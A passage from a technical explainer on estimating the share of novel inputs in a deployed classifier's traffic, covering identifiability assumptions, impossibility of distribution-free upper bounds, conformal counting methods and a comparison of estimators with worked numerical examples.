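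Zhu and colleagues object that the approximation differs from the method in the theorem, because it copies familiar and novel inputs alike. Copying more of the most familiar-looking inputs into the reference sample lowers their ratio, which raises the estimate of α. That may reduce the error if the original estimate was too low, but it creates an error if the original estimate was right.

The A–D example, where the true share is 0.20, shows how arbitrary the correction can be. The figures here assume equally large samples, with 10% copied. Under the narrow source, the ordinary answer is correct, but copies drawn evenly from A and B raise it to about 0.22. Under the broad source, A, B and C have equal ratios, so the classifier gives no basis for choosing among them. If the copies come from all three in proportion, the reference sample keeps its composition and the answer stays at 0.10. If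 they all happen to be of type C, the answer rises to 0.34.

This approximation is convenient because it requires no outside knowledge from the operator, but that also limits it. Any procedure that uses only the two samples must give the same answer for every novel source that could have produced them. Such a procedure can raise an estimate that tends to be too low, but it can't determine how large the correction should be.

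### Subsampling with a known upper bound

Zhu and colleagues bring in outside knowledge explicitly. Suppose that in some region A of familiar inputs the operator knows s, the highest probability that a deployment input there is familiar. Their first theorem is

1 − α = s · (the lowest value of P/P0 within A).

Irreducibility is the special case in which A includes everything the familiar source produces and s is 1. Under the broad source, if the operator knows that 8 in 9 images of type A are familiar, then 1 − α is 8/9 times the ratio of 0.9, or 0.8, so α is 0.2.

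A second version of the theorem lets the operator reuse any existing estimator. The operator supplies a function u(x) that is never below the probability that input x is familiar. Within some region, u(x) must also be no higher than s, the maximum of that probability there. The algorithm, SuMPE, has three steps:

1. Keep each deployment input with probability u(x), discard the rest, and record the fraction c that remains.
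2. Run an ordinary estimator on the thinned deployment sample and the reference sample to get the largest familiar share that could explain the thinned sample.
3. Multiply that share by c to get 1 − α.

For the broad source, let u be 8/9 for type A and 1 for everything else. Thinning reduces type A from 0.45 to 0.40 of the original traffic, so c is 0.95. The share of A in the thinned sample is 0.40/0.95 = 0.421, and its ratio to P0 is 0.842, the lowest of the three. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.8, so α is again 0.2. Thinning works because it removes as many type A images as the novel source added, which makes A an anchor set. Zhu and colleagues show that, with large samples, the error can shrink at about the rate that an anchor set allows.

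A loose bound can still improve the estimate. If the operator knew only that at most 95% of type A images are familiar, the estimate would be 0.145, which lies between α0 and the truth. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, a bound that is too high removes part of the error or none of it, but never adds to it. A bound that is too low can introduce error. If u were 80% for type A, where the true figure is 89%, the estimate would be 0.28.

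SuMPE was tested with four existing estimators in ten settings, all of which violated irreducibility. One setting used simulated gamma-ray spectra and another used artificial normal distributions. The other eight used four standard datasets, with 10% or 20% of the familiar examples moved into the novel class. Without SuMPE, the estimates of α were too low on average in 37 of the 40 combinations of estimator and setting, as the theory predicts. In the setting with normal distributions, β was about 0.09, which should make estimates of α too low by about 5.4 percentage points on average. Two of the estimators had average errors of 6.0 and 6.3 points.

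SuMPE reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 combinations. On the gamma-ray data, it cut one estimator's error from 16.3 to 4.2 points and another's from 4.5 to 1.3. Regrouping did less well in these tests. With one estimator, DEDPUL, it increased the error in eight of the ten settings, usually by overshooting. The novel share in these experiments was never below 25%, so they don't show how SuMPE performs when only a few percent of inputs are novel. Except on the gamma-ray data, SuMPE also had labelled examples to learn the bound from.

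Whether an operator could know such a bound depends on the field. In radiation detection, established techniques give a minimum for the background in part of the spectrum, which limits how much of the signal can be caesium. In marketing, Zhu and colleagues take the bound from surveys, reasoning that people express interest in a product more often than they buy it. They can recover the exact share only if interest and purchase are also equally likely for at least some customers. For the public-health case, they estimate how often people with the condition report it, using patients known to have it.

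The operator of an image classifier has no comparable physics or survey to draw on. To know that at most 89% of *Calineuria*-like images are *Calineuria*, someone has to label a sample of them from deployment. The figure also depends on α, so it goes out of date when α changes. Suppose the operator measured 8/9 while the broad source was active and kept using that figure after the source disappeared. All type A images would now be familiar, so the bound would be too low, and SuMPE would estimate a novel share of 11% when the true share was zero.

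### Features that are independent among novel inputs

An assumption about the internal structure of P1 can also single out one share. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, assume that two features are independent within a class, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. With a clean reference sample, only the novel class has to satisfy this assumption.

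Suppose the software records whether an insect is dark and whether it is large (the numbers are again invented). Among familiar insects, 40% are both, 40% are neither, 10% are only dark and 10% are only large. Among novel insects, each combination makes up 25%, so size and colour are independent. If the true novel share is 0.2, the four combinations make up 37%, 37%, 13% and 13% of the deployment sample, in the same order. The lowest ratio of deployment percentage to familiar percentage is 0.925, so α0 is only 0.075. Each candidate share again implies a particular novel distribution.

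| Candidate share | Both | Neither | Dark only | Large only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

If the novel share were 0.075, a novel insect would never be both dark and large, and if it were 1, dark insects would usually be large. The features are independent only if the share is 0.2, so the independence assumption identifies the true share even though irreducibility fails.

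Hirose and colleagues estimate the share by finding the value at which the average product of the two features equals the product of their averages. This gives a quadratic equation, which may have two solutions, so they suggest repeating the calculation with different functions of the features and keeping the solution that works both times. A variant requires only that the two features be independent after taking other features into account.

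Hirose and colleagues compared the new method with three estimators that rely on irreducibility or a stronger assumption, using one artificial and three real datasets, with 2,000 inputs in each sample. The new method had the lowest error on all four datasets, between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. The best competitor on each dataset had an error between 2.7 and 7.7 points. But the researchers had made the new method's assumption true by drawing the two sets of features independently within each class.

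They also looked for naturally independent pairs in two real datasets. In the breast cancer dataset, they found 88 pairs when they treated benign tumours as the novel class and 86 when they treated malignant ones as novel. In the dry bean dataset, they found two pairs for one variety and four for another. When the true novel share was 50%, the average errors ranged from 1.8 to 5.0 percentage points. But they found the pairs by testing labelled examples of the "novel" class, and an operator facing unknown inputs doesn't have such examples.

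Hirose and colleagues' method allows a partial check without labels. After estimating the share, the operator can calculate the implied novel distribution and test whether the features are independent in it. In simulations with 1,000 inputs per sample, the test rejected independence 91.5% of the time when the features had a correlation of 0.2, and 3.8% of the time when they were independent. With 500 inputs, it detected the same correlation only 57% of the time. They also warn that choosing among many pairs of features creates a multiple-testing problem, because some pairs will pass by chance.

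The check is weak for simple features. With two yes-or-no features, independence imposes only one equation, and the estimator already uses it to choose the share. In the insect example, any share that solves the equation will pass the test perfectly, even if size and colour are related among novel insects. For larger tables, Kanamori and colleagues count (a − 1) · (b − 1) equations, where a and b are the numbers of values the two features can take. Two ten-valued features give 81 equations for one unknown share, so a false solution would require an unlikely coincidence. The researchers say the check can catch a wrong assumption but can't prove that the true novel class has independent features.

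The independence assumption is hardest to justify when novel inputs come from several species. Suppose size and colour are independent within each of two unknown species, but one species is mostly large and dark and the other mostly small and pale. Across the two species combined, large insects tend to be dark, so the assumption fails. Kanamori and colleagues prove more generally that features are never independent in a mixture of two or more components if the components differ enough in their individual features.

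Their own method recovers the components one at a time and doesn't need a clean reference sample. It needs at least as many deployment samples as there are components, and the proportions must differ sufficiently between samples. To recover every component from independence alone, each component must also have some pair of features that are independent within it. For BugID, a familiar source and five unknown species would require at least six samples, so the operator would have to know roughly how many unknown species to expect before deciding how many streams to visit.

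## Why can data show that novelty is present but not that it is rare?

An operator has only finite samples, so they must estimate even the minimum novel share, α0. Two samples of 10,000 inputs can be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 2.4% of the traffic is novel. Showing that at most 3% is novel requires an assumption about what the novel inputs look like, however large the samples are.

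### A lower bound from any flagging rule

Take any rule that flags some inputs and passes the rest. As before, the fraction of deployment inputs that it flags is a = α · r + (1 − α) · f, where r is its recall and f its false alarm rate. Since r can't exceed 1,

a ≤ α + (1 − α) · f.

Rearranging this gives the lower bound of Blanchard and colleagues:

α ≥ 1 − (1 − a) / (1 − f).

The fraction on the right is the share of deployment inputs that pass, divided by the share of reference inputs that pass. Familiar inputs pass at the same rate in both samples, so only novel inputs can lower the pass rate in deployment. The drop requires the fewest novel inputs if the rule rejects all of them.

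If a rule fixed in advance flags 2% of 10,000 reference inputs and 7% of 10,000 deployment inputs, the lower bound on the share of novel deployment inputs is 1 − 0.93/0.98, or 5.1%.

Part of that difference could be chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample fraction can stray from the true one: for n independent inputs, it errs in a given direction by more than √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) with probability at most δ. For 95% confidence, we can allow each sample an error probability of 2.5%, which gives a margin of 1.36 percentage points. Moving both pass rates in the unfavourable direction gives

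1 − (0.93 + 0.0136) / (0.98 − 0.0136) = 0.024.

So at least 2.4% of the traffic is novel, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound here because it doesn't account for small percentages varying less from sample to sample. A normal approximation would give a lower bound of about 4.3%.

The bound also falls short of α whenever the rule misses novel inputs. With unlimited data it equals

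α · (1 − (1 − r) / (1 − f)).

For the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, a true share of 5% gives a lower bound of 4.4%. If a rule flags novel and familiar inputs equally often, the lower bound is zero.

Blanchard and colleagues show that if P1 is irreducible, some rule brings the bound as close to α as we like. That rule may have to flag all but the most clearly familiar inputs. But a rule that passes only 2% of a reference sample of 10,000 passes 200 inputs, and the margin of 1.36 points is equivalent to 136 inputs. The best rule in practice therefore balances the risk of missing novel inputs against sampling error.

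This margin assumes that the rule was fixed in advance. An operator who tries 1,000 rules on the same data and reports the best result needs a margin that covers all of them. That margin is 2.3 points, which lowers the bound in the example from 2.4% to 0.4%. Trying every threshold on one fixed anomaly score does not widen the margin, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin for all thresholds at once.

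The calculation can also test whether any novelty is present. With two samples of 10,000, the bound exceeds zero only if the alarm rates differ by more than 2.7 percentage points, the sum of the two margins. The test doesn't require irreducibility, since a lower bound on α0 is also a lower bound on α.

### Why no upper bound exists

A distribution-free upper bound on the novel share α is a number, calculated from the two samples, that is at least α with 95% probability whatever the familiar and novel distributions are. A bound of 100% always qualifies but is useless. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful bound exists when the familiar inputs have a continuous part, even if the novel distribution P1 must be irreducible. A formula that gave a bound below 100% more than 5% of the time in any one situation would break its 95% guarantee in another.

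The proof compares two streams of larvae that produce almost the same data. A slightly simplified version uses a range of lengths so narrow that only one familiar larva in a million falls inside it. One stream contains only familiar larvae, so α is 0%. The other contains only a novel species, so α is 100%. This species has the same distribution of lengths as the familiar larvae, except that none of its members fall in the narrow range.

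If an operator measures 10,000 larvae from the all-familiar stream, there is a 99% chance that none are in the narrow range. Such samples are just as typical of the all-novel stream. So if a formula gives "at most 3%" for 95% of the samples from the all-familiar stream, it must also give "at most 3%" for at least 94% of the samples from the all-novel stream, where the right answer is 100%.

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. For ten billion larvae, we can choose a range that contains one familiar larva in a trillion, and the same argument applies. Assuming an anchor set doesn't help either, because the narrow range is itself an anchor set, where familiar larvae sometimes fall and novel ones never do. The assumption guarantees that we could determine α from unlimited data, but it sets no limit on how much data we would need.

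Other statistical questions have the same asymmetry. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives the example of counting a distribution's modes, or peaks. A sample can show with 95% confidence that there are at least three, but it can't rule out further peaks too small to detect. Similarly, a tiny change in the deployment distribution can raise α0 from 0% to 100%, as in the two streams, but a small enough change can't lower it by much.

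### No universal rate of convergence

Blanchard and colleagues also construct an estimator that converges to α0 as both samples grow. This is consistent with their impossibility result because the sample size needed depends on the situation, and no single size is enough for all of them. In the all-novel stream, if each sample had ten million inputs, about ten reference larvae and no deployment larvae would fall in the narrow range, which begins to reveal the difference. A narrower range would require more data.

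They conclude that no estimator has a universal rate of convergence. For any estimator and any fixed sample sizes, some pair of distributions gives an average error of at least about 17 percentage points. The two streams raise that figure to close to 50, because an estimate based on nearly identical data can't be close to both 0% and 100%. The √(log n / n) rate for anchor sets therefore applies to a particular anchor set, and with a smaller set it takes more data for the error to fall.

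### The exception for a finite list of types

A useful upper bound is possible if inputs can take only finitely many values. Suppose the software sorts every image into type A, B or C, and both samples of 10,000 contain 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all six percentages gives a margin of about 1.5 points. The lowest ratio of deployment to reference frequency that fits the data is about 18.5/21.5, or 0.86, for type C. So α0 is at most about 14%, with 95% confidence.

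The two-stream argument fails here because all three types are too common to go unnoticed. If a fourth type made up 1% of both samples, the margin would allow it to be absent from deployment, and the upper bound would again be 100%.

Sorting images into a few broad types doesn't avoid the impossibility result for images in general. The 14% limits α only if at least one of the three types contains no novel images, and broader types make that less likely. If the software sorted images of an unknown stonefly into A, B and C in the usual proportions, they would not change these percentages.

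### Counting novel inputs in a batch

An operator may want to know how many of this week's inputs are novel, which can differ slightly from α times the number of inputs. One approach starts by converting each anomaly score into a conformal p-value, which compares it with the scores of m reference inputs:

p = (1 + the number of reference inputs that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

With 999 reference inputs, an input that outscores all of them has a p-value of 0.001. A familiar input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any detector, provided the operator either keeps the reference inputs out of the detector's training or treats them exactly like the deployment inputs during training. A poor detector will seldom give novel inputs small p-values, but the 5% limit for familiar inputs still holds.

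Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, use closed testing to turn these p-values into a lower bound on the number of novel inputs. Closed testing takes every possible group of deployment inputs and tests the hypothesis that the whole group is familiar. If a group passes, its members could all be familiar. The largest group that passes therefore shows how many inputs could be familiar at most, and the lower bound is the number of inputs outside that group.

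One example uses seven reference scores (5.42, 5.86, 6.16, 6.55, 6.8, 7 and 7.11) and five new ones (6.51, 7.56, 7.61, 7.84 and 11.5). A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether a group ranks higher overall than the reference inputs, gives p-values of 0.625 for the lowest new score and 0.125 for each of the others. With only seven reference inputs, no single input can have a p-value below 1/8, so none can count as novel at the 5% level.

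| Group tested | p-value | Could all be familiar? |
|---|---:|---|
| All five | 0.015 | No |
| The four highest | 0.003 | No |
| 6.51 and any three others | 0.036 | No |
| 6.51 and any two others | 0.092 | Yes |

The largest group that passes has three members, so we can be 95% confident that at least two of the five inputs are novel. The same tests show that at least one of the top three is novel, but they don't establish that either of the top two is.

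The guarantee holds because the set of truly familiar inputs is one of the groups tested. There is at least a 95% chance that this group passes, and if it does, the bound can't exceed the true number of novel inputs. The same reasoning covers every subset at once, so an operator can decide which subset to examine after seeing the scores. For several standard tests, it is enough to check the least suspicious group of each size, so the operator doesn't have to test all 2^10,000 groups in a batch of 10,000 inputs.

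Magnani and colleagues tried the method on simulated particle collisions, where the "novel" events were a rare kind of decay. They used 10,000 familiar events to train the detectors, 1,000 to choose among six detectors and five tests, and another 1,000 to calculate the p-values. Each batch contained 10,000 events, and the bounds had 90% confidence.

| Novel events in the batch | Median lower bound | Batches in which the test found novelty |
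|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 200 | 0 | 16% |
| 500 | 68 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 624 | 98% |
| 1,500 | 1,094 | 100% |

When 10% of events are novel, the bound captures most of them, but at 2% it is usually zero. Using separate data to choose the detector and test also matters. When the researchers instead picked the combination that gave the most striking result on the batch itself, they falsely detected novelty in 47% of the batches that had none.

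They also tested novel inputs designed to look ordinary. A simulated adversary drew three familiar inputs at a time and kept the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. The scores of these inputs weren't unusually high, but they were bunched more tightly than the scores of familiar inputs. The five standard tests were ineffective, but a test that estimated the distribution of the novel scores from the data detected the novel inputs.

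An operator who flags inputs for review may care more about how many of the flagged inputs are novel. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) put an upper bound on the number of familiar inputs that fall below each p-value threshold. The joint distribution of the familiar inputs' p-values depends only on their ranks, so they can simulate it with random numbers and draw a curve that stays above the count at every threshold with, say, 95% probability. As an invented example, if an operator flags 700 inputs and the bound at that threshold is 260 familiar ones, then at least 440 of the flagged inputs are novel, with 95% confidence.

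Because the curve covers all thresholds, the operator can choose one after seeing the results. The usual procedures for this problem control the average proportion of false alarms over many repetitions, which doesn't limit the proportion in any particular week. But these bounds also set only a minimum on the number of novel inputs among those flagged, and no maximum on the number of novel inputs that passed.

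### Testing against a tolerated share

Some tests specify a maximum acceptable novel share, which makes them sound like upper bounds. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) considers a hospital that wants to buy medical images from other providers. The hospital's own images are the reference sample, and each provider sends a small trial batch. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it, is that a provider's novel share is at most a tolerated value, such as 10%.

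One version of the test counts the images that look ordinary, meaning those with conformal p-values above a cutoff. The cutoff in the experiments was about 0.12, and roughly 88% of familiar images exceed it. If 10% of a 40-image batch is novel, about 36 images are familiar, and about 32 of those should look ordinary. A count far below 32 is evidence of a larger novel share.

The test's p-value is the probability of a count this low if exactly 10% of the provider's images are novel and none of the novel ones looks ordinary. Any that do look ordinary can only raise the count and make rejection less likely, so the test is valid for any distribution of novel images.

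Rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that α is above 10%. This is a lower bound, which the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues allows. An operator could repeat the test for every tolerated share and report the highest one rejected as a lower confidence bound on α. To get an upper bound, the operator would have to reject the opposite hypothesis, that α is at least 10%. The theorem shows that no distribution-free test can reject that hypothesis more often than its permitted error rate.

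A provider that passes may therefore still be heavily contaminated. Vejling and colleagues guarantee a limit on the share of exclusions that are wrongful, not on the contamination of the providers that remain. In simulations with ten providers of retinal images, whose novel shares ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, the test kept 19% of the providers above a tolerated share of 10%. When the tolerated share was 20%, it kept 30% of the providers above it.

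### What an operator can report after a quiet week

Suppose the rule flags 2% of the 10,000 deployment inputs, the same as in the reference sample. The lower bound is then zero, which is compatible with any α. The operator can report finding no evidence of novelty and state how much of a given kind of novelty the test would probably have detected.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for this. They study what fraction of a benchmark's questions a language model saw during training, which leads to the same mixture equation. For a flagging rule, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, their formula becomes

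smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 · √(f · (1 − f)) / ((r − f) · √N),

where 1/N is the sum of one over each sample size. Two samples of 10,000 give an N of 5,000. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the answer depends heavily on recall.

| Assumed recall on the novel inputs | Smallest share detectable with 80% probability |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 6.2% |
| 2% | None |

A single percentage would be misleading without the assumed recall. In the last row, the rule flags novel inputs no more often than familiar ones, so the number of flags that week would not rise even if every input were novel. Halving the share the operator wants to detect quadruples the number of inputs needed.

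The formula is a large-sample approximation and can overestimate the chance of detection. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes for an 80% chance of detection in nine experiments, but the actual chance was between 1% and 74%, probably in part because the recommended samples were small. Simulating the complete test on labelled examples worked better, giving a chance of 79% to 92% in the eight experiments where it recommended a sample size. They also used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a lower bound on the share, which was zero in every trial with 512 questions. For a share of 10% to 20%, a bound above zero would have required about 3,500 to 79,000 questions per group.

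Animal-health authorities have a similar problem when they want to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof is impossible because no test is perfect and nobody can test every animal. Authorities instead choose a "design prevalence", a hypothetical infection rate they want to be able to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers atypical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, gives the example of a 10% design prevalence. If at least 10% of the animals are infected, the programme has a more than 95% chance of finding a case. If it finds none, up to 10% could still be infected.

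If 10% of a large herd is infected, a veterinarian with a perfect test needs to sample 29 animals to have at least a 95% chance of finding a case, because the chance of missing every case is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. If the test detects only half of the infected animals, the veterinarian needs to sample 59. Veterinarians can measure how often a test detects a known disease, but an operator can't measure a detector's recall on an unknown kind of input.

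The operator can, however, measure recall on a named kind of novel input. At the threshold its builders reported, BugID rejected 77% of the images of other invertebrates and 20% of the images of known stoneflies. For two samples of 10,000 images, the formula gives a smallest detectable share of about 2.5%. After a week with no detectable rise in rejections, BugID's operator could report: "We found no evidence of unknown animals. If at least 2.5% of the images had shown animals like our test invertebrates, we would have had about an 80% chance of detecting them." This doesn't cover unknown stoneflies that look like *Calineuria*. To put an upper limit on their share, someone would have to label deployment images.

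## How do the main estimators work, and which way do they err?

Nearly every estimator of the novel share, α, looks for the kind of input whose frequency has fallen most between the reference sample and the deployment sample. It divides that kind's deployment frequency by its reference frequency and subtracts the result from 1. With unlimited data, this gives the minimum novel share, α0. With finite samples, chance makes some ratios too low, and a method that searches for the lowest ratio tends to pick one of these and report too much novelty. A method reports too little novelty if it adds a safety margin against chance, or if its classifier can't isolate a group of purely familiar inputs.

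### Rescaling a classifier's output

The method of Elkan and Noto (2008) starts with a classifier trained to tell the reference sample from the deployment sample, with equal total weight on each. Let g(x) be the probability it gives that input x came from the reference sample. Ivanov (2019), in *DEDPUL*, writes out what a perfect classifier would return:

g(x) = P0(x) / (P0(x) + P(x)), so P(x) / P0(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).

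The lowest value of (1 − g)/g is the estimated familiar share, and 1 minus that value is the estimated novel share. The probability that a deployment input is familiar is the familiar share times g/(1 − g) for that input.

A perfect classifier is never very confident that an input came from the reference sample, because familiar inputs appear in both samples. If α is 5%, g should reach only 0.513 for inputs that are certain to be familiar. An output of 0.523 for those inputs would give an estimate of 8.8%, and an output of 0.503 would give 1.2%. Ivanov points out that regularisation, a common way to prevent overfitting, can pull g towards 0.5, which makes the estimate of α too low. Overconfidence makes it too high, and a single overconfident output is enough because the formula uses only the lowest value.

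### The slope of the ROC curve

Scott (2015) uses only the order of the scores, so the classifier's probabilities don't need to be accurate. A ROC curve plots the fraction of deployment inputs flagged, a, against the fraction of reference inputs flagged, f, for every alarm threshold. Scott draws a line from each point on the curve to the corner where both fractions are 1, and takes the lowest slope. Each slope is (1 − a)/(1 − f), so subtracting it from 1 gives the lower bound that Blanchard and colleagues derived for any flagging rule.

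Near that corner, few inputs pass the rule, so the slope depends heavily on chance. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, found that taking the lowest raw slope gave poor estimates. Scott's version replaces 1 − a with an upper confidence limit and 1 − f with a lower one. This raises every slope, so the method tends to underestimate α. The implementation that Garg and colleagues tested leaves out the extra allowance for trying many thresholds, because including it would make the underestimate considerably worse.

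### Best Bin Estimation

Garg and colleagues use the same ratio but apply the margin differently. Their method, Best Bin Estimation, takes any classifier that scores more familiar-looking inputs higher, plus inputs from each sample that were held out of the classifier's training. For each cutoff, the "top bin" contains the inputs that score at or above it.

1. For each cutoff, calculate p, the fraction of reference inputs in the top bin, and u, the fraction of deployment inputs in it.
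2. Choose the cutoff with the lowest value of u/p + (1.01/p) · (√(ln(4/δ) / (2·n_u)) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2·n_p))), where n_u and n_p are the numbers of deployment and reference inputs and δ is the permitted error probability.
3. Report 1 − u/p at that cutoff, without the margin.

(The printed algorithm swaps the definitions of the two fractions, which would turn the ratio upside down.)

The following example uses 10,000 inputs from each sample, a true novel share of 10% and a δ of 0.05. The counts are invented.

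| Reference inputs in bin | Deployment inputs in bin | Novel inputs among these | Ratio u/p | Margin | Ratio plus margin | Implied novel share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 430 | 0 | 0.860 | 0.598 | 1.458 | 14.0% |
| 2,000 | 1,805 | 5 | 0.903 | 0.150 | 1.052 | 9.8% |
| 5,000 | 4,530 | 30 | 0.906 | 0.060 | 0.966 | 9.4% |
| 8,000 | 7,350 | 150 | 0.919 | 0.037 | 0.956 | 8.1% |
| 9,500 | 9,050 | 500 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 4.7% |

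The smallest bin is pure and would contain 450 deployment inputs on average. Here it has 430 by chance, which raises the implied share to 14%. A method that took the lowest raw ratio would report that figure. Best Bin chooses the bin with 8,000 reference inputs and reports 8.1%. If it kept the margin in its answer, as Scott's method does with a tighter formula, it would report 1 − 0.956, or 4.4%, which is a valid lower bound at 95% confidence but a poor estimate.

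Novel inputs in the top bin always push the estimate of α down. If v is the fraction of all novel inputs that fall in the bin, then with unlimited data the estimate is

α · (1 − v/p).

In the chosen bin, v is 15% and p is 80%, which explains the whole gap between 10% and 8.1%. A smaller bin is usually purer but more affected by chance. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 6 percentage points in the 500-input bin and 1.3 points in the 5,000-input bin. With a million inputs in each sample, the margins would be a tenth as large, and Best Bin would choose the bin with half of the reference inputs and give an estimate of about 9.4%.

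Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the best one available with that classifier by at most

(C / p*) · (√(ln(4/δ) / n_u) + √(ln(4/δ) / n_p)),

where C is a constant and p* is the fraction of reference inputs in the bin with the lowest true ratio. If that bin is pure, the best available estimate is α itself, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof requires at least 2·ln(4/δ)/p*² inputs in each sample, though the printed theorem omits the square. For a p* of 5%, that means about 3,500 inputs instead of 175.

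Operators can't use this bound as an error bar. With 10,000 inputs per sample and a p* of one half, the constants in the proof limit an underestimate to about 24 percentage points and put no useful limit on an overestimate. The operator also doesn't know p*, which is why the theorem doesn't contradict Blanchard and colleagues' proof that no useful distribution-free upper bound exists.

### Testing whether the remainder is a valid distribution

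Patra and Sen (2016) test candidate shares one by one, applying the subtraction that defines α0 to cumulative curves, which show the fraction of scores below each value. The remainder after removing the familiar part must therefore rise from 0 to 1 and never fall.

Suppose half of the reference scores lie below some value but only 45% of the deployment scores do. If the novel share were 5%, the remainder at that value would be (0.45 − 0.95 · 0.50) / 0.05, or −0.5, which is impossible. At 10% it would be zero, so 10% is the smallest share that this point allows. If chance had lowered the deployment figure to 44%, the smallest share would be 12%. Some points on a real curve will be too low by chance, so requiring the remainder to be valid at every point would overestimate α0.

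Patra and Sen therefore allow small violations. For each candidate share, they find the closest curve that never falls, mix it back with the familiar scores, and measure how far the result is from the observed deployment curve. As the samples grow, this distance shrinks to zero if the candidate share is at least α0, but not if it is smaller.

Liu and colleagues developed a bootstrap version that decides how much distance to tolerate by simulating new samples from the fitted data. For each share they try (0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on), they simulate many deployment samples and recalculate the distance. They stop at the first share whose actual distance falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the simulated distances. They call this range "entirely heuristic" and note that raising the upper percentile tends to lower the estimate.

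Ramaswamy and colleagues (2016) apply the same idea to whole inputs, using a kernel embedding, which represents each distribution as a point in an abstract space based on a measure of similarity between inputs. The remainder lies on the straight line from the familiar point through the deployment point, and a smaller candidate share puts it further along that line. The smallest possible share corresponds to the point where the line leaves the region of valid distributions. Because noise makes the edge of this region hard to locate, their KM1 method allows points within a fixed distance of the region, while KM2 uses the rate at which the distance changes.

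### Fitting the distribution of classifier scores

In *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, Jain, White and colleagues (2016) compare how well different shares fit the data. Every share from α0 to 1 should fit equally well, and the fit should get worse below α0. Their algorithm, AlphaMax, builds the distributions from many small overlapping curves and measures the fit at 99 candidate shares. It then smooths the results and looks for the share where the slope changes most sharply. Distributions are hard to estimate this way when inputs have many features, so they first reduce each input to one classifier score.

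Ivanov's method, DEDPUL, also uses classifier scores. It estimates the densities of the reference and deployment scores, divides the first by the second at each deployment input, and smooths the ratios. Ivanov objects to using only the most extreme ratio because noise at that point makes the estimated novel share too high. DEDPUL instead uses expectation–maximisation, which repeatedly averages over all deployment inputs.

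In the example with image types A to D and the narrow novel source, α is 20%, and the ratio of reference to deployment frequency is 1.25 for A and B, 0.95 for C and 0 for D. The calculation starts by assuming that every deployment input is familiar. The probability that an input is familiar is then the assumed familiar share times the ratio for its type, capped at 1. The average of these probabilities over the deployment sample is 84%, which becomes the new familiar share. Repeating the calculation gives 80.8%, 80.2% and 80.03%. The estimated novel share therefore rises from 0% to 16%, 19.2%, 19.8% and 19.97%, approaching the correct 20%.

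With noisy densities, the estimated share of familiar inputs can instead fall to zero, which would mean every input is novel. DEDPUL then switches to a fallback that looks for a bend in the curve, much as AlphaMax does. Ivanov reports that the estimate sometimes falls to zero when familiar inputs are extremely rare in deployment, which is the opposite of most operators' situation.

### Retraining the classifier between estimates

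A classifier trained to tell deployment inputs from reference inputs gets contradictory labels, because most of the familiar deployment inputs look just like reference inputs. A large neural network can eventually memorise which individual inputs came from deployment. It then does worse at recognising novelty in inputs it wasn't trained on.

Garg and colleagues address this with a procedure called (TED)ⁿ, short for Transform-Estimate-Discard. It first trains the classifier on the two samples in the ordinary way, for 100 passes through the data in their main experiments. Before each further pass, Best Bin estimates the familiar share from the held-out inputs. The procedure then temporarily discards that fraction of the deployment training inputs, starting with the most familiar-looking, and trains the classifier to separate the reference inputs from the remaining deployment inputs. A better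 classifier gives a purer top bin, which improves the next estimate.

In tests of the procedure, the true novel share was 50%. The CIFAR tests used small photographs, and the familiar class was either five of ten categories or one of two animals, cats or dogs. The MNIST tests used handwritten digits, either 0–4 against 5–9 or 1 against 7, and the IMDb test used positive and negative film reviews. The errors are in percentage points.

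| Test and type of network | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan–Noto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR, five categories, ResNet | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR, five categories, all-convolutional | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR, five categories, simple network | 22.5 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR, cats and dogs, ResNet | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 22.6 |
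| CIFAR, cats and dogs, all-convolutional | 6.6 | 12.8 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| MNIST, 0–4 and 5–9, simple network | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7, simple network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| IMDb reviews, BERT | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

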